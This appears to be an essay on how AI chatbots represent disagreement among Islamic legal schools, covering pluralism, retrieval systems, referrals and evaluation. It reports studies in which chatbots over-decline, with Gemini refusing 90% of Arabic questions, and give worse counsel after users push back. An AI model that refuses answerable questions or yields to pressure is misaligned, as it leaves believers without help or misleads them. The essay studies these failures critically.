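An AI system can preserve disagreement by finding out which tradition the user follows and showing who holds each view and why. When the answer depends on a judgement about the user's own life, it can refer them to a suitable person. Developers have built most of these features in some form, but researchers have done little to test whether the features change what believers understand or do.

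### Two answers to one question

Suppose a man in Kuala Lumpur has washed for prayer, his wife touches his arm, and he asks a chatbot if he has to wash again. A flattened answer might be:

> No, you don't need to wash again. Touching your wife does not break your purity. The Prophet's wife Aisha recalled that he would push her feet aside while he was praying and then carry on.

This is a fair account of Hanafi law, and the hadith is genuine. But most Malaysian Muslims follow the Shafi'i school, so by his own community's standard the man would pray without being pure. He would also have no idea that anyone disagreed. A better answer might be:

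> Scholars disagree about this, so the answer depends on which school you follow. Shafi'is, the majority in Malaysia, say you must wash again if your wife's skin touched yours, because they take the Qur'an's words "touched women" literally. Hanafis say you don't need to, because they read the words as a polite reference to sex. Malikis and Hanbalis say it depends on whether there was desire. All four schools agree that you must be in a state of purity to pray. If you don't know your school and need to pray now, washing again satisfies all of them. If that is difficult, perhaps because your wife needs your help to move around, your mufti's office can tell you whether an exception applies. They would need to know what help she needs and whether anyone else could give it.

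The referral is useful because the man learns when to ask, whom to ask and what the mufti will need to know. The Malaysian office considered details like these when it let a wife wash her disabled husband for prayer. A line such as "please consult a scholar" at the end of every answer gives him none of this information, and people soon skip it.

A man who is late for prayer may not read the longer answer. Its advice to wash again when in doubt could also move practice towards the Shafi'i rule. Asking first which school he follows would help with both problems, because a man who says he is Shafi'i needs only the Shafi'i rule and a sentence noting that other schools differ.

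### Three kinds of pluralism

Giving the full list and giving a single ruling to someone known to be Shafi'i are different kinds of pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. One is named after the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.

| Kind | What the model does | With the question about touch | Best suited to |
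|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Explains all four schools' positions | A study question |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a chosen perspective | Gives a Shafi'i the Shafi'i rule | A request for a ruling |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Says "wash again" 90% of the time if 90% of the population would say so | Simulating or surveying a population |

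Distributional pluralism is a poor way to guide anyone, since a man who asked the same question twice might get two different rulings. It can also hide serious errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example that applies here. Suppose 80% of one community would wash again, compared with 20% of another community of the same size. A model that reversed those figures would be wrong about both communities but would still give the correct combined figure of 50%.

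None of the three suits a crisis. Suppose a woman whose husband has hit her asks if she may leave the house without his permission. A survey of jurists' opinions could delay her when she needs to get out, and a strict ruling could persuade her to stay. The system should first ask whether she is safe and tell her how to reach emergency help. The legal question can wait, and when she wants religious advice, it should come from someone who isn't close to her husband.

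### Asking whom the user follows

There is some evidence that a little information about the user changes an answer a great deal. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 140 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a colleague who takes credit for your work. The dilemmas were based on a medieval collection of Qur'anic verses and hadith. The user pushed back once in each conversation, and two AI judges scored the replies from −1 (harmful by the tradition's standards) to +1 (excellent).

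Every system scored higher when told that the user was a practising Muslim. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.28 to 0.73, while Ansari, an Islamic assistant that already assumes its users are Muslim, gained only 0.05. On dilemmas not specific to Islam, the general systems cited scripture in 64% to 98% of their first replies when told the user's religion, and in at most 4% otherwise. The secular tone that Wingate and colleagues found may therefore be quite easy to change.

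This study is weaker evidence that an AI should ask which school a person follows, because Kadous and Olsen chose a collection that Muslims of different schools read, to avoid live disputes. No human users took part, and scholars have not yet formally reviewed the dilemmas or the scoring.

Many believers couldn't name their school, so a system could instead ask where they learned to pray or which mosque they attend. It should let people decline to answer, and shouldn't guess the answer from their name or language. In some countries, a stored record that someone has left Islam could put them in danger.

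### Finding the right source

Once the system has identified whom the user follows, it has to use the right source for the question. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Qatar, released in March 2026, that sorts Islamic questions into nine types before answering them in Arabic or English. If someone asks for the wording of a verse, the system copies it from a stored Qur'an. If someone asks how to divide an estate, a calculator applies fixed rules. For rulings, the system retrieves legal documents, and the model has to state its assumptions, keep the ruling separate from the evidence, and cite its sources. The other types include prayer times, almsgiving and greetings.

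The system classified 90.1% of 705 real questions correctly. GPT-5 got 89.3% right without any special training, so the sorting is not much of an advance. The calculator is more interesting because, in inheritance cases where the schools disagree, it shows the competing divisions side by side, such as the Hanafi one and the majority one. A family can then see how much money depends on the choice of school.

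For a question about touch, the model would summarize the documents it retrieved rather than use a calculator. If none of them covered the Maliki view, the summary probably wouldn't either. Abbas and colleagues admit that the inheritance calculator may cover only selected schools or disputes, and they list better coverage of the schools as future work. The nine types don't include a request for human help. The system is meant to recommend a scholar for serious or personal matters, but it would presumably route a wife's question about whether her husband's angry words have divorced her the same way as a question about music.

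Good sources also don't guarantee a good answer, because a citation can show that a tradition allows an exception without settling whether the exception applies. In one of Kadous and Olsen's dilemmas, a user wants to reconcile two brothers by telling each of them kind things the other never said. Ansari retrieved a genuine teaching that permits a well-meant untruth to make peace, called the plan "highly praised" and wrote the messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model Ansari is built on, was given a one-page guide to good counsel but no retrieval. It refused and suggested truthful messages instead. The AI judges strongly preferred the refusal. Some scholars might well side with Ansari, which is a good reason to have scholars review the scoring.

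### Showing what is agreed and what is disputed

A list of verdicts can leave out the most useful part of a disagreement. For example, the schools differ on whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes, because Muhammad did this for an Ethiopian king. Hanafis and Malikis accept that he did, but regard it as a privilege for him alone. It would be accurate to report that two schools are for the practice and two against, but a reader would learn much more from an answer explaining that all four schools accept the story and disagree about whether it sets a precedent.

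Technical terms can also mislead. *Wajib* has a special meaning in the Hanafi school, but elsewhere it means the same as *fard*, or obligation. A side-by-side list that didn't explain this could make schools appear to disagree when they don't, or the reverse.

Most questions don't need a list of schools. *SAHM* (2026), a test of Islamic finance, found significant dispute in 14.4% of its questions. The share was 22% for zakat, the obligatory alms, but only 8% for interest. If a chatbot attached four opinions to every answer, it would make the real disputes harder to notice and suggest others that don't exist.

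Current chatbots seem to handle disagreement unevenly. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from people in Australia and the United Kingdom who put set questions to chatbots of their choice. When Australians asked what breaks ritual purity, the answers gave more detail on the schools' differences, including those about touching women. The British answers were shorter and mostly kept to broad principles. The participants' choice of chatbot or wording could easily explain this. Claude and Gemini generally showed more awareness of the schools than ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

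Akbar and colleagues also found that chatbots commonly mixed several views without naming the scholars who held them. This is only slightly better than giving one view, because a user who reads that "some scholars allow it" can't look up those scholars' reasons or tell whether they are major jurists like Abu Hanifa or amateur bloggers.

Developers could train models to present several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single model, even a small one. An earlier method needed a separate model for each community and another to combine their answers. But a model trained to present several views may still attribute them to the wrong people.

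### When should a system decline, and when should it refer?

A system that doesn't know an answer should say so, but it can easily do this too often. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, August 2025) introduced the FiqhQA test. It has 960 items, made from 120 questions in Arabic and English, mostly about worship and family law, with a separate answer for each of the four Sunni schools.

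On a tenth of these, they tested abstention by telling models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". The results with this warning included:

| Model | Language | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | English | 0% | 56% | 45% |

Neither Gemini in Arabic nor GPT-4o in English performed at a level that would be acceptable in a mufti. Gemini failed to help nine people out of ten, though it misled almost nobody. GPT-4o answered everyone and misled nearly half of them.

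Gemini also declined to answer far more often in Arabic (90% of the time) than in English (20%), although the English questions were translations of the Arabic ones. Some of this difference was justified, since without the warning Gemini got 26% of answers fully right in Arabic and 41% in English. But that gap in accuracy is much too small to explain the difference in how often it declined.

These figures are rough. Each language had only about 48 questions, so Gemini's excellent record in Arabic is based on about five answers. Its English figures also add up to 105%. Companies have since replaced all these models with stronger ones. Better models can be right more often without declining to answer more often, but their developers still have to decide how confident a model should be before it answers.

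Declining to answer is also different from referring someone to an authority, because a person who reads "I don't know" still has to work out whom to ask. Atif and colleagues add that declining isn't enough in financial and social matters, and that a competent system should identify what is missing from the question and ask for it.

Referral makes the most sense when more knowledge of the law wouldn't settle the matter. The man whose wife touched his arm doesn't need a mufti, because his school's books contain the answer. A husband who can't say what he meant by "go back to your family" does need one, and a Catholic who wants absolution needs a priest.

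A referral can also do harm. The nearest authority may be hours away, or may be the person the user is afraid of. In *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026), chaplains designed chatbots for fictional students, including Maya, who has stepped away from the religion she grew up in and wants to think without being judged. If a chatbot sent her straight back to that religion's clergy, she might end the conversation. It could instead ask whether there is anyone she would trust, then offer options such as a chaplain, a scholar in another city, a telephone service or a counsellor.

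A good referral could also reduce the risk of stagnation. With the user's permission, the system could send the mufti a short account of the problem and the opinions it had found. The mufti would then hear about new problems, such as synthetic Qur'an reciters, and wouldn't have to research them from scratch.

### Does a list of opinions help people or let them choose the easiest?

A believer may read four opinions and still not know what to do. Others will pick the most convenient one. Akbar and colleagues found that when people told chatbots they were confused by conflicting scholars, the chatbots consistently advised them to follow qualified scholars and avoid "fatwa shopping". But a system that lets users change schools with a tap makes such shopping very easy.

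Borrowing from another school can be legitimate, as the Malaysian office's ruling for the disabled man shows. A chatbot could follow that example by keeping to the user's own school and, if the user describes a real difficulty, suggesting that they ask about an exception.

AI guidance would also have to withstand pressure from users. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found people warning each other online that AI reinforces what users already prefer. In Kadous and Olsen's tests, all eight systems gave worse counsel on average after users pushed back, and they gave way most when users insisted or made a personal appeal. A single instruction not to retract sound advice because someone was hurt or insistent raised Ansari's score after pressure from 0.48 to 0.84.

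The same firmness could be a mistake in a real dispute. One pressure tactic in the tests was a false appeal to authority, such as "my sheikh said it's permitted". The better systems checked the claim and improved their advice. But if a user says that his sheikh doesn't require washing after touch, the sheikh may be correctly following the Hanafi school. A chatbot that argued would be overruling a local teacher on a point the teacher is entitled to decide. It should stand firm on what each school teaches, but accept the user's word about which school he follows.

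### Who decides which views count?

Someone has to choose which opinions go on the list. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Many muftis would object that popularity doesn't make a ruling sound. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, where a fringe view gets the same space as a mainstream one, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

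Even the list of four schools omits Shia law and differences within a school. For example, the official Saudi committee holds that touch never breaks purity, so a Saudi who asked for "the Hanbali view" might get a ruling that the country's own scholars reject.

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, proposes making these choices public. In hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, a horizon is the background of history and expectations that a reader brings to a text. Razeghi argues that a language model has no such background, so its designers should write one for it. This "artificial horizon" would list the sources the system may use, the tradition it follows and the assumptions it makes. For a scripture assistant, it might specify one denomination and the commentaries the assistant relies on.

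Users could read the horizon, switch to another, and compare the answers side by side. Designers could change a horizon only by a set procedure, with a record of who changed what and when. In religious matters, the community would decide which horizons were appropriate, and named human authorities would be responsible for them.

This is an attractive idea, and Razeghi offers it partly as a guard against lock-in, which can happen when people start to treat one early configuration as the tradition itself. But if a community's authorities decide which horizons are available, they can remove their rivals' horizons. A Sunni council might leave out Shia readings, or a government might approve only its own. Razeghi wants users to be able to switch horizons and challenge them, but the authorities would have to allow that. The proposal is also purely conceptual, with no tests on users.

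Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) say in *Fanar 2.0* that building Qatar's AI platform domestically "enables alignment with national values". Fanar-Sadiq is part of that platform. But the platform's main language model began as Google's Gemma 3, so some of its assumptions may come from a company in California.

Scholars also need a way to correct mistakes once a system is in use. Ahmad recommends boards of jurists, reviews whenever a model changes, and a clear way for scholars to report errors. Atif and colleagues have opened FiqhQA to corrections from experts. They admit they know the Hanafi school best and fixed several of its entries themselves, so mistakes about the other schools may remain.

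It would make sense for Maliki scholars to control the Maliki entry. A critic from another school could comment beside the entry but not delete it. Dissenting views would then appear with the main text, much as Isserles's glosses appear on the page of Karo's code.

### How could anyone tell whether a design works?

User tests so far provide little evidence of whether these designs work. People have used Fanar-Sadiq about 1.9 million times. They rated 6,441 of its answers, roughly one in 300, and liked 77.4% of those. But users may like an answer because it excuses them from washing. *God says we are right!* (2026) describes a study in which Muslims said they distrusted AI on religion and preferred scholars, then chose the AI's answers when they didn't know who had written them. Those answers had serious faults that users often couldn't recognise. The study suggests that a warning label won't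 achieve much, because people can agree with the warning and still prefer the answer.

Standard tests can penalise a system for showing disagreement. The annotator guide in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) uses a question about touching a spouse as an example, and acknowledges that some questions have several valid answers. But the test has only one reference answer for each question, so a reply that set out all four positions could be marked wrong. *SAHM* is fairer because it accepts any legitimate ruling, but a system that always gave the Hanafi ruling could still get full marks. Elmahjub and colleagues come closer to what is needed with a question that asks for two opposing opinions on a flawed sales contract and the basis for each.

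Better measures would follow the question from the first reply to what the user does afterwards.

| What to find out | How to test it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system show real disagreements? | Ask disputed and undisputed questions in everyday language, and have scholars from each school check the replies | It leaves out schools or invents disputes |
| Does it follow the user's school? | Ask the same question as a follower of each school | It is much less accurate for one of them |
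| Do users understand the answer? | Ask them the next day what their school requires and whether others differ | They remember one rule and think all Muslims share it |
| Do referrals help? | Contact willing users two weeks later | They reached nobody, or the advice made things worse |
| Can scholars correct it? | Report known errors and see how long they last | The errors return with the next model |

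Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to receive either a chatbot's ordinary answers or the fuller ones, with a specific referral where needed. If the fuller answers worked, more Shafi'is would follow the Shafi'i rule while knowing that Hanafis don't, and more people with hard cases would reach someone who could help. Wu and Bodhwani's review of 70 works suggests that much remains to be done. Of the works that met its stricter criteria, four tested whether models show the full range of reasonable views, and all four judged this against a population as a whole, not a particular country or a group within it, such as the followers of one religion.
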